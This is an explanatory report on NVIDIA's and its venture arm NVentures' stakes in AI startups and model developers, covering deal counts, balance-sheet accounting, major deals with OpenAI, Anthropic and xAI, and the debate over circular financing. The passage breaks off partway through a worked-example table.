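# NVentures and NVIDIA's Stakes in AI Startups

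## How NVentures and NVIDIA invest

NVentures is the venture capital arm of NVIDIA, the California company whose chips most AI developers use to train and run their models. It buys minority stakes in startups with NVIDIA's own money. NVIDIA also buys stakes directly, through its corporate development team. These direct investments include its largest holdings, such as its stakes in OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude). On October 25, 2026, NVIDIA's balance sheet listed all its shares in other companies at $109.7 billion, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended that day.

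In January 2024, NVIDIA's stakes in private companies totaled only $1.3 billion. Their growth since then has started arguments about whether NVIDIA is in effect paying customers to buy its chips, and about how much power the stakes give it over AI developers, rival chipmakers and AI policy. Both arguments depend on details that news coverage tends to leave unclear, including which part of NVIDIA made an investment.

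### The venture arm, the parent and Inception

An independent venture fund raises money from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, usually for a term of about ten years. Its managers earn a yearly fee and a share of the profits, and they must eventually sell the fund's stakes to pay the investors back. A corporate venture arm invests its parent's cash. It has no outside investors to repay and no closing date, and it can accept a lower return on a startup that is useful to the parent. The startup may get engineering help and sales contacts that an independent fund could not offer. But it also takes on a shareholder that may be its supplier or a possible competitor, and that may lose interest when the parent's strategy changes.

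NVIDIA set up NVentures in the early 2020s. Its head, Sid Siddeek, had worked for NVIDIA when the company was young. One of his first jobs was carrying presentation materials between investor meetings for its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2023 account of its investing, NVIDIA described three channels, including corporate investments and NVentures. Vishal Bhagwati, who led corporate development, oversaw the corporate investments, 14 of which NVIDIA had announced since the start of that year. They were meant to produce joint work with other companies and improve NVIDIA's products. NVentures had made 19 investments to date, and its stated aims were "strong financial returns" and a wider range of companies building on NVIDIA's technology.

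The third channel, NVIDIA Inception, is a free support program for startups. It launched in 2016 and takes no equity. Members get technical resources, discounts on NVIDIA products and cloud computing credits. Inception had more than 17,000 members in 2023. NVIDIA also runs the VC Alliance, a network of outside venture firms. It offers those firms introductions to a pool of over 30,000 AI startups and fast-tracks Inception applications from companies they have already backed. Through these programs, NVIDIA works with far more startups than it owns shares in, and it can get to know a company before deciding whether to invest.

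It is hard to tell from a startup's business whether NVIDIA invested in it directly or through NVentures, and only checking each deal will settle it reliably. Runway and Synthesia both make AI video tools, yet NVIDIA listed Runway as a corporate investment and Synthesia under NVentures. Drug discovery was an NVentures specialty, but NVIDIA's stake in Recursion, a drug-discovery company, was a corporate investment.

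### Deal counts

Most published deal counts come from PitchBook, which tracks private-market deals and treats NVIDIA and NVentures as separate investors. Marina Temkin used its data in *Nvidia's AI empire*, a widely copied TechCrunch list of NVIDIA's startup investments, and put NVIDIA's 2025 total at nearly 67 venture deals. BusinessDay (2025) gave the same figure, up from 54 in 2024, and specified that it excludes NVentures, which took part in about 30 deals in 2025 and one in 2022. Invezz's *How Nvidia is funding the AI boom with billions in global startups* (2026) gave 12 rounds for NVIDIA itself in 2022. The remaining figures in the table come from an early-2025 edition of the TechCrunch list, which survives in a reworded copy, livesciencenet's *Nvidia's AI empire* (2025).

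| Year | NVIDIA, without NVentures | NVentures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 1 or 2 |
| 2023 | 34 | no figure |
| 2024 | 49 to 55 | 24 |
| 2025 | 67 | about 30 |

The range for 2024 probably reflects deals that became known later. The early-2025 list had 49, while OODAloop's *Nvidia is accelerating its AI startup investing spree* (2025), also based on PitchBook data, listed 55 by that autumn. Either way, the number of NVIDIA's own deals grew more than fivefold in three years, and NVentures went from almost no deals to about one every twelve days.

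Datahyena's *A chipmaker was in one of every eleven $100M rounds* covers the 903 venture rounds of $100 million or more announced between October 2025 and September 2026 with at least one named investor. NVIDIA or NVentures invested in 79 of them. The venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz invested in 75 and 73. Salesforce, the next most active corporate investor, invested in 32, and AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI chips, invested in 16.

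NVIDIA itself joined 65 of the rounds, and NVentures joined only 14 without its parent. NVentures makes around 30 deals a year, so it must do much of its investing in smaller rounds. These figures count participation, so an investor that put in $5 million counts the same as one that led the round with $5 billion. Datahyena could also count only investors named in news coverage.

### What the venture arm buys

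Biology was the early core of the NVentures portfolio. Of the 18 companies that NVIDIA named as examples in 2023, seven worked on drug discovery, including Genesis Therapeutics, Terray and Generate. A more recent example is Basecamp Research, which uses BioNeMo, NVIDIA's software for biological AI, to develop a family of models called EDEN for drug design and genetic medicine. Edison Scientific, another NVentures company, is building an automated researcher called Kosmos that reads scientific papers and proposes hypotheses. Kosmos uses an NVIDIA model to extract figures, tables and equations from the papers.

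Robotics has since become just as prominent. According to *NVentures*, the venture arm's web page, Skild AI is building one model meant to control any robot on any task. Skild trains the model in simulated physics, using NVIDIA's Isaac Lab and Cosmos software, so that it can adapt to a new body or a broken part with little or no retraining. The page also lists the robot makers Agility Robotics and 1X as portfolio companies. Invezz names NVIDIA itself, rather than NVentures, as the backer of Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots, and of the self-driving company Wayve.

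NVentures' investment in Emerald AI has a different motive, which is to help data centers get power for NVIDIA's chips. A data center running tens of thousands of these chips needs a grid connection, and in much of the United States the wait for one is long. Emerald's software, Conductor, schedules a data center's computing work together with its batteries and on-site generators, so that the site can draw less power when the grid is short of it while protecting service to the customers renting the machines. A utility has less reason to turn away a data center that can cut its demand. If the idea works at scale, NVIDIA gains both from the NVentures stake and from having more of its chips switched on.

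Links between chips are also a bottleneck, because large models run across thousands of processors that constantly exchange data, and copper wiring carries fast signals only over short distances. Ayar Labs makes optical connections that move data between chips as light. NVIDIA holds this stake itself rather than through NVentures, which fits a technology that could end up inside NVIDIA's own systems. In 2017, before it created NVentures, NVIDIA invested in Deep Instinct, an Israeli security company that uses deep learning to detect malicious software.

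The portfolio companies in these cases either build on NVIDIA's software or remove an obstacle to using more of its chips. NVIDIA openly describes NVentures as helping companies embed NVIDIA technologies such as BioNeMo in their products. A startup that has done so has a practical reason to keep buying NVIDIA hardware, whether or not a contract requires it.

NVIDIA also owns stakes in companies that supply model developers (companies that train their own large AI models) or sell products built on such models. Its corporate investments include Databricks, a data platform on which businesses train and run models; Scale AI, which prepares training data; Perplexity, a search company; and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Synthesia is the only NVentures investment in this group.

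### Europe and Korea, autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, NVIDIA announced investments country by country. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) reported that Huang named five planned recipients at an event in London in mid-October: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. Boltz builds AI models for drug discovery, and Riverlane works on correcting errors in quantum computers. French startups received money on the same tour. Five days after the London news, NVIDIA announced investments in four German companies. Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) described these investments as part of a pledge to invest $10 billion in Europe.

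The companies were small. In *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, Butcher (2026) wrote that the British and French ones already held less than $200 million in total, and argued that all of them fitted NVIDIA's strategic direction.

The Korean announcement followed on November 9, at a forum that NVIDIA hosted with the country's science ministry. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA announces Point2 investment and plans backing for Korean AI firms* (2026) lists an investment in Point2 Technology and planned investments in Motif Technologies, RLWRLD and Upstage. Point2 connects chips and server racks by radio-frequency signals instead of copper or optical links. RLWRLD develops models for robots with five-fingered hands, and Motif and Upstage train language models. NVIDIA gave no amounts or timetable for the three planned investments.

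NVIDIA made these announcements under its own name, without mentioning NVentures. They also served a diplomatic purpose. Governments in Europe and Korea want domestic AI companies, and NVIDIA, which needs those governments' goodwill, can earn some of it fairly cheaply by backing local startups.

### How the holdings appear in the accounts

NVIDIA's balance sheet separates shares that trade on an exchange, called marketable equity, from those that don't. NVIDIA records marketable equity, such as its stake in the chip-design software maker Synopsys, at the market price. Non-marketable equity consists mainly of shares in private companies. Because these have no daily price, NVIDIA records them at what it paid, writes them down if they lose value, and otherwise changes the figure only when it can observe a new price, typically because the company has sold similar shares in a later funding round.

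Suppose NVIDIA pays $100 million for a stake and a year later new investors buy similar shares at twice the price. NVIDIA then records the stake at about $200 million, with some adjustment for differences in shareholders' rights. Without a new round, the stake stays at $100 million however well or badly the company is doing, unless NVIDIA writes it down. The recorded values can therefore be out of date, and either too high or too low. A round that NVIDIA joins can also raise the recorded value of the shares it already held.

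| Date | Non-marketable securities ($ billion) | Marketable equity ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.3 | |
| January 2025 | 3.4 | |
| January 2026 | 22.3 | 12.9 |
| April 2026 | 43.4 | 30.2 |
| July 2026 | 51.2 | 42.8 |
| October 2026 | 65.5 | 44.2 |

The July figure in the private column, $51.2 billion, consists of $47.9 billion of non-marketable equity and $3.3 billion of stakes in firms that finance data centers and other infrastructure. NVIDIA uses the equity method for those stakes, which means it books its share of each firm's profit. The October figure probably includes equity-method stakes too, so the July total is the right number to compare it with.

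New purchases account for most of the rise in the private column. In the year to January 2026, NVIDIA added $17.4 billion of private stakes, marked existing ones up by $2.4 billion and wrote off $101 million, according to the annual-report note that edgar.tools (2026) reproduces. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for July shows another $31.0 billion of additions in six months.

NVIDIA's marketable equity rose by $12.5 billion between April and July. In the same quarter, it reclassified $12.3 billion of holdings that it had counted as private, mainly because companies it already owned shares in had begun trading publicly. This reclassification could account for nearly all of the increase.

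NVIDIA spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies, public and private, in the nine months to October 25, 2026, almost twelve times the $4.95 billion it spent a year earlier, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. That is close to the $61.2 billion it spent on buying back its own shares. The pace eased a little, from an average of about $21 billion a quarter in the first six months to $15.7 billion in the third quarter. Huang was no longer chief executive when the company published these results. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, expected Huang's interim successor, finance chief Colette Kress, to continue the strategy with "a little more conservatism".

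Gains and losses on the stakes count toward NVIDIA's profit even when it sells nothing. In the first half of the fiscal year, the six months to July, the listed holdings produced $12.5 billion of unrealized gains, equal before tax to about a tenth of the company's net income. All but $1.5 billion of that came in the first quarter. Net gains on all equity stakes were $1.8 billion in the third quarter, after a $1 billion loss on the private ones. That loss is small relative to a private portfolio of $65.5 billion, but in the previous six months NVIDIA had written down private stakes by only $150 million, and the portfolio as a whole had gained value.

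NVIDIA could not sell much of this quickly. In July, about three-quarters of its listed holdings were subject to lock-ups, agreements that bar an investor from selling for a set period. One $5.0 billion block remains restricted until December 2027. NVIDIA records that block under "other assets", so it is missing from the usual totals and probably from October's $109.7 billion.

NVIDIA's listed holdings also appear in its Form 13F, a quarterly report that US law requires from institutions managing at least $100 million of US-listed shares. The form gives the name of each holding, the number of shares and their market value on the last day of the quarter. It is due within 45 days of that date. Reporters use it to find out which listed companies NVIDIA has bought or sold shares in. It does not include private companies, purchase prices or any supply agreement that came with the shares.

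These gaps are large for NVIDIA. In July, $10.8 billion of its interests in listed companies were in unregistered warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) and convertible preferred stock, which a 13F normally leaves out. That leaves at most $36.9 billion, out of about $99 billion in total, that could appear on the form. The form would have left out OpenAI and Anthropic, both still private then, and almost everything NVentures owns. The balance sheet gives no separate figure for NVentures, so the venture arm's share of the total is not public.

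## NVIDIA's stakes in AI model developers

In 2023, NVIDIA joined other investors in model developers' funding rounds and rarely said how much it invested. By 2026, it was agreeing to buy $10 billion or $30 billion of shares at a time from labs that had also agreed to use its chips.

The newer deals state computing capacity as the electrical power a data center draws, measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and can run several hundred thousand of NVIDIA's current chips.

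| Developer | Date | NVIDIA's amount | Size of round | Chip or cloud commitment announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | June 2023 | not published | $1.3 billion | cluster of 22,000 NVIDIA chips |
| Cohere | June 2023 | not published | $270 million | none |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | about $100 million (reported) | $6.6 billion | none |
| xAI | October 2025 | up to $2 billion (reported) | $20 billion | separate vehicle to buy NVIDIA chips |
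| Reflection AI | October 2025 | not published | $2 billion | none |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $30 billion (announced) | $110 billion, later $122 billion | 5 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines Lab | March 2026 | not published | not published | at least 1 gigawatt |
| Mistral | September 2026 | not published | €3 billion | none found with the round |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $10 billion (contracted) | $26 billion placement beside the public offering | 1 gigawatt, announced a year earlier |

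### The early minority stakes

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, NVIDIA and three wealthy individuals. It was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then NVIDIA's best chip, with NVIDIA and the GPU cloud company CoreWeave. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. In an early license-and-hire deal, Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. According to press reports, Inflection used the money to pay its investors slightly more than they had put in, and they kept their shares in the smaller company that remained, which turned to selling software to businesses. NVIDIA therefore probably lost no money on the investment.

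Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, raised $270 million in the same month from investors including NVIDIA, Oracle and Salesforce. NVIDIA invested again in 2025, alongside AMD. In July 2025, Reka, which builds models that handle text, images and video, raised $110 million from investors including NVIDIA and the data company Snowflake. NVIDIA also took small stakes in AI21 Labs, Adept, Imbue, Sakana AI, Essential AI and Writer.

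NVIDIA has worked more closely with Mistral, in Paris, than with most of these developers. In July 2024 the two companies released Mistral NeMo, a language model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it together on NVIDIA's cloud service and let anyone download it and use it commercially. In June 2025 Mistral announced Mistral Compute, a cloud business in France that would start with 18,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. This made Mistral a GPU cloud provider as well as a model developer, and a much larger customer for hardware. NVIDIA took part in Mistral's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds and in its €3 billion round of September 2026, the largest AI round in Europe according to *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026).

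In most of these early investments, the developer made no public promise to buy NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA had little need for one in 2023, when few developers had a practical alternative to its hardware.

By late 2025, NVIDIA was an investor or prospective investor in most of the best-funded AI labs. NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) lists model builders whose spending on computing was rising: Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. NVIDIA had invested, agreed to invest or reportedly invested in each of the seven.

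### OpenAI

NVIDIA bought its first OpenAI shares in October 2024, in a $6.6 billion round that valued the company at $157 billion. NVIDIA's reported contribution of about $100 million would have bought less than 0.1% of OpenAI.

On September 22, 2025, NVIDIA and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for a much larger investment. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems, and NVIDIA would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into service. They planned to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

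A letter of intent sets out what the parties hope to agree and usually does not bind them to it. NVIDIA listed the 10-gigawatt partnership among the highlights of its next quarterly results, but warned investors in its filings that a definitive agreement might never follow. By the end of January 2026, the press was reporting that the talks had stalled. Huang said the $100 billion had never been a commitment.

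NVIDIA instead bought shares in an ordinary, though very large, funding round. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was raising $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. Other investors later brought the total to $122 billion and the company's valuation to $852 billion. At that valuation, $30 billion buys about 3.5% of the company. OpenAI also said it would use 3 gigawatts of NVIDIA capacity for running its models and 2 gigawatts for training them. Neither company published a schedule tying NVIDIA's payments to those gigawatts, so the original letter's plan to release the money in steps seems to have been dropped.

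The amount NVIDIA has paid so far of the $30 billion is not public, but its accounts set some limits. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that it spent $18.6 billion on securities of private companies in the quarter to April 26, so it cannot have paid OpenAI in full by then. It is very unlikely to have done so by July either, because it added $31.0 billion of private stakes over the six months to July, and paying OpenAI in full would have left only about $1 billion of that for Anthropic and every other private company.

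NVIDIA had promised but not yet invested $27 billion as of April and $25 billion as of July. It expected to pay $18 billion of the July amount by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027. It described the July commitments as investments in "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", but did not break them down by company. The July total probably still included part of the money promised to OpenAI.

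In August 2026 NVIDIA took on a different and potentially larger obligation to OpenAI by agreeing to cover defined parts of an OpenAI affiliate's data center rent and power bills if the affiliate defaults, up to a total of $105 billion. The affiliate is to lease data centers with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing load in Pike County, Ohio, from affiliates of the developer SB Energy. The guarantees take effect in nine phases as builders finish the site, with the first phase due in fiscal 2029, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. The amount at risk is expected to shrink over each 20-year lease. NVIDIA also has the option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

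In return, the site will host only NVIDIA systems, with limited exceptions. This is a much firmer hardware commitment than any published with the shares. The guarantee is worth up to about $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with $10 billion of equity per gigawatt in the abandoned letter. But NVIDIA pays only if OpenAI defaults, and it gets no shares if it pays.

### Anthropic

On November 18, 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a three-way deal. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, running on NVIDIA systems. NVIDIA would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Caproasia put Anthropic's valuation at $350 billion. This was Anthropic's first commitment to run on NVIDIA infrastructure at scale, and NVIDIA gave the initial amount as 1 gigawatt.

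The companies linked the cloud purchase and the investments in their announcement but did not say whether each depended on the other. In a filing at the time, NVIDIA called its pledge an agreement "subject to certain closing conditions" but did not explain the conditions. Anthropic has since disclosed larger commitments to Microsoft. The final prospectus for its public offering shows at least $47.2 billion due through June 2033.

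NVIDIA paid part of its pledge in February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic said the total included some of the money that Microsoft and NVIDIA had promised, but did not say how much. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists "Nvidia Ventures" as an investor in that round. This is probably a loose label rather than evidence that NVentures was involved, since NVIDIA reported the investment as its own.

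NVIDIA's next purchase came with Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO). In September 2026, Reuters reported that NVIDIA was considering investing up to $10 billion (*Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic then hoped to raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. By November it had scaled back its plans, and *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) listed NVIDIA, Google and the chip manufacturer TSMC among the cornerstone investors.

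Anthropic arranged to sell shares to NVIDIA through a private placement alongside its public offering, rather than in the offering itself. The placement was a direct sale of $26 billion of shares to seven companies at the offering price. The other six, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), were Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. All seven supply Anthropic or make parts for its suppliers.

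Anthropic's IPO priced at $83 a share on November 18. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, reviewed the final prospectus and found that NVIDIA's $10 billion would buy 120,481,927 shares, or 0.91% of the company. Because NVIDIA had committed a fixed sum, it would have received more shares, about 135 million, at $74, the midpoint of Anthropic's advertised range. The sale to NVIDIA was due to close immediately after the IPO.

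Cape Fear Advisors suggested that this purchase fulfilled the 2025 pledge, but said the connection was its own inference. However, the pledge was for up to $10 billion and NVIDIA had already paid some of it in February, so at least part of the November purchase must be beyond the pledge. NVIDIA's total stake should also be larger than 0.91%, because that figure excludes any shares it bought in February and still holds.

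At the $350 billion valuation of the original pledge, $10 billion would have bought NVIDIA nearly 3% of Anthropic, before dilution from later share sales. At the IPO price, it bought about a third as much. The shares NVIDIA bought in February, however, had risen considerably in value by November.

The IPO gave all of these shares a public market price, but NVIDIA could not easily sell them right away. It signed no lock-up on the placement shares, but they are restricted securities, which US rules generally bar from public sale for at least six months. They also belong to an unlisted class, so they may not appear on NVIDIA's Form 13F even though Anthropic is now a public company.

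### xAI and its merger into SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named NVIDIA and AMD as strategic investors in a $6 billion round in December 2024. Its next deal with NVIDIA had a more complicated structure. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that xAI was close to raising $20 billion, tied to chips for its data center in Memphis, and that NVIDIA would contribute up to $2 billion.

The plan relied on a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for a single transaction. The vehicle would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and up to $12.5 billion from lenders, and spend the money on NVIDIA processors. It would lease the processors to xAI for five years and use the rent to repay the lenders. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders would have a claim on the processors. xAI would get the processors without paying for them up front, and NVIDIA would make a sale to a company it had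 partly funded.

A share in such a vehicle is a claim on leased chips and the rent they earn, not a share in xAI. Published reports do not make clear how NVIDIA's money was divided between the vehicle and xAI itself. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had closed a $20 billion round and again named NVIDIA as a strategic investor, but it did not say how much NVIDIA had invested.

The following month, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in exchange for its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX went public in June, and NVIDIA had to disclose its holding for the first time. Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026) reported that NVIDIA owned about 122.8 million shares on June 30, worth nearly $21 billion.

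The reported $2 billion cannot explain a stake of that size. If NVIDIA had put all of it into xAI shares at a valuation of $200 billion, roughly what xAI was worth in late 2025, it would have owned 1% of xAI and then about 0.2% of the merged company. For that to be worth $21 billion, SpaceX would need to be worth around $10 trillion, about twice the highest value NVIDIA had reached by late 2025. NVIDIA must have bought many more shares, either in xAI's other rounds or from SpaceX. SpaceX's listing is also the most likely reason for most of the $12.3 billion that NVIDIA moved from private to listed holdings that quarter.

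NVIDIA has kept the stake, which EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026) put at 130.5 million shares on September 30. NVIDIA therefore still has an interest in xAI's models, but they are only a small part of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

### Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI

NVIDIA has also backed labs that had released little or nothing when it invested. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. The lab raised $2 billion that July from investors including NVIDIA and AMD. In March 2026 it agreed to deploy at least 1 gigawatt of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, starting in 2027, and NVIDIA announced a further investment that it called significant. Neither company gave the amount, so outsiders can't tell how much of the hardware NVIDIA's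 money would pay for.

The evidence for a stake in Safe Superintelligence is weaker. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company in 2024 to build a safe superintelligent system before selling any product. Reuters reported in April 2025 that NVIDIA and Alphabet, Google's parent, had invested. The company was valued at $32 billion, according to other reports at the time. NVIDIA has not published an amount or terms.

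NVIDIA led a $2 billion funding round in October 2025 for Reflection AI, a startup founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers. Reflection wants to build leading models with downloadable weights, as an American alternative to Chinese ones. This suits NVIDIA commercially because companies that download a model must buy or rent chips to run it.

### Votes, information and purchase duties

Anthropic is the only one of these developers for which NVIDIA's voting rights are reasonably clear. The placement shares are Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares but generally no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as mainly strategic business partners. If NVIDIA sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally convert to voting stock.

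A vote would give NVIDIA little influence anyway. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

Large investors in private companies usually negotiate contractual rights, which often include regular financial statements and the chance to buy into later rounds. A board seat typically goes to an investor that leads a round, and others may get an observer, who attends meetings without voting. NVIDIA has not announced a board seat at any of the developers discussed here. It is not public whether NVIDIA has observers or what financial or technical information it receives as a shareholder.

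Owning shares in an AI lab does not in itself give NVIDIA a right to the lab's business. Any obligation to buy from NVIDIA would be in a supply or cloud contract, and the public terms of its deals leave the labs some freedom. Anthropic says it can move work between chips from NVIDIA, Amazon, Google and AMD according to price and performance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab have announced gigawatts of computing capacity, but the companies have not published prices, full delivery schedules or penalties for buying less. The exclusivity at the Ohio site came with NVIDIA's guarantee and covers only that site.

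NVIDIA's regular reports add little detail on individual labs. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that NVIDIA had last named Anthropic in a quarterly report in November 2025, although NVIDIA's February 2026 results release mentioned the investment. NVIDIA has said that its remaining equity commitments are "subject to certain contingencies", but not whether a lab that cut back its chip purchases could lose the money.

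## Whether NVIDIA is financing its own sales

Many of the companies NVIDIA owns shares in also use its chips. When one of them spends NVIDIA's money buying those chips or renting them from a cloud company, some of the money comes back to NVIDIA as revenue. Critics call this circular financing and argue that it inflates NVIDIA's sales and would make a downturn worse. NVIDIA replies that the demand is real and that its customers raise most of their money elsewhere.

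### The critics' case

Accounting rules treat NVIDIA's investment in a customer differently from its sales to that customer. When NVIDIA buys the customer's shares, it records no expense, because it has exchanged cash for another asset. The investment reduces profit only if the shares later lose value. When the customer buys chips, NVIDIA records revenue and profit immediately. A supplier could therefore report fast growth while investing much of its cash back in its customers.

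If AI spending fell, NVIDIA would lose sales, and its shares in customers would lose value at the same time. Kisner, the Water Tower analyst, told Osmonbekov that this leaves NVIDIA "double exposed". Kisner thought that NVIDIA could afford its investments, but that a cynic could accuse it of generating its own demand.

Two investors known for betting against overpriced companies made the argument famous in November 2025. Jim Chanos, who bet against the energy trader Enron before it collapsed in 2001, told Yahoo Finance that NVIDIA was putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips. He was also concerned about growing use of debt, according to *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, wrote that NVIDIA was one of several AI companies with "suspicious revenue recognition".

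Burry's longer argument does not depend on false accounting. His first Substack post, which Fortune (2025) covered, compared NVIDIA with Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment in the late 1990s. Cisco sold real equipment to real customers, but those customers built more capacity than they could use, and Cisco's orders fell sharply in 2001. In *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, Burry (2026) accepted that demand for NVIDIA's chips was strong but argued that it came from a small group of buyers and was distorted by a phase of heavy training and benchmarking "that will not last." NVIDIA passes the distortion on to its suppliers through long-term commitments, which had reached $119 billion by April 2026.

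NVIDIA has confirmed some of this concentration. In April, three direct customers owed it 64% of its unpaid invoices, up from 56% in January. But direct customers include server makers and distributors, so three of them can supply many final users.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining NVIDIA's accounting in November 2026, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026), but it has not disclosed what it is looking at. Nobody has established a link to NVIDIA's investments, and the inquiry could end without charges, as *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (Hürriyet Daily News) noted.

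### The comparison with Lucent

Lucent, a large American maker of telephone equipment, is the usual example of vendor financing gone wrong. In the late 1990s many new telecom companies wanted to build networks but had little cash. Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment and guaranteed some of their other borrowing. By September 2000 it had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales.

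Lucent's loans to new telecom companies produced sales at first. Then investors stopped funding those companies, and many went bankrupt. Lucent lost both the customers and much of the money it had lent them. Its share price fell from above $80 in late 1999 to below $1 in 2002. Separately, the SEC charged Lucent in 2004 with improperly booking more than $1.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000.

NVIDIA differs from Lucent in two ways. It has mostly bought shares, which a customer does not have to repay, so its money does not itself push a struggling customer toward bankruptcy. If the customer does fail, however, lenders are repaid before NVIDIA. NVIDIA can also absorb far larger losses than Lucent could. It generated $69.9 billion of free cash flow in the six months to July 2026, according to quarterly results from NVIDIA (2026). But it spent more than that, $87.7 billion, on other companies'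 shares, its own shares and dividends, and it raised $24.9 billion of new debt.

### NVIDIA's reply

Reuters' *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (2025) reported that NVIDIA sent stock analysts a point-by-point answer to Burry and other critics in November 2025. In response to the Lucent comparison, NVIDIA wrote that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue", by which it meant loans that customers pay off over several years. It said its own customers paid within 53 days. But NVIDIA did use vendor financing under a broader definition that includes buying shares in customers and guaranteeing their debts.

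The 53 days is a standard ratio, unpaid invoices divided by average daily sales. By the same method, it was about 45 days in April 2026 and 60 in July. A supplier that lets customers pay later is in effect lending to them, so a lasting rise would support the critics' argument. One quarter is weak evidence, because the ratio also rises when a company ships many of its products near the end of the quarter.

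NVIDIA's second point was that its investments were small, at $3.7 billion for the quarter and about $4.7 billion for the year to date, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. It denied using special-purpose vehicles and described its only disclosed guarantee as too small to matter. This defense was reasonable at the time, but it no longer holds. NVIDIA spent twelve times as much on shares in the first nine months of the following fiscal year, and its guarantees have passed $100 billion.

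NVIDIA also argued that the companies in its portfolio raise most of their capital from outside investors. That is true of the largest deals. NVIDIA promised about a quarter of OpenAI's $122 billion round, for example. But outside investors can also be financing their own sales. Amazon, which sells computing power to OpenAI, promised another $50 billion, so two suppliers accounted for about two-thirds of the round.

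Burry was not persuaded. The American Bazaar quoted his answer: "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco."

NVIDIA's most important argument is that demand for its chips exceeds supply. When it announced its results that month, Huang said "cloud GPUs are sold out". If NVIDIA can sell every chip it makes, a customer that uses NVIDIA's money buys chips that someone else would have bought. The investment then affects who gets the chips but not NVIDIA's total sales.

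### A worked example

Suppose NVIDIA invests $10 billion in a model developer. The developer spends 80% of the money, $8 billion, on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends 60% of that on NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA gets $4.8 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, close to its actual margin, it has $3.6 billion left after the cost of making the chips.

The percentages are illustrative, but 60% is plausible. NVIDIA has put the total cost of a gigawatt of computing at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Its revenue estimates for the Ohio site imply that $35 billion to $47 billion of this would go to NVIDIA. A cloud bill also covers electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit, so NVIDIA's share of the bill is lower.

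The $4.8 billion is the amount that returns to NVIDIA, which doesn't measure how much NVIDIA would have earned without investing. The table below shows how the result changes with the share of sales that are additional, meaning they would not have happened without the investment. The last column is the $10 billion minus the additional gross profit, before tax.

| Share of sales that is additional | Additional revenue | Additional gross profit | Net cost of the stake |
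|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $10.0 billion |
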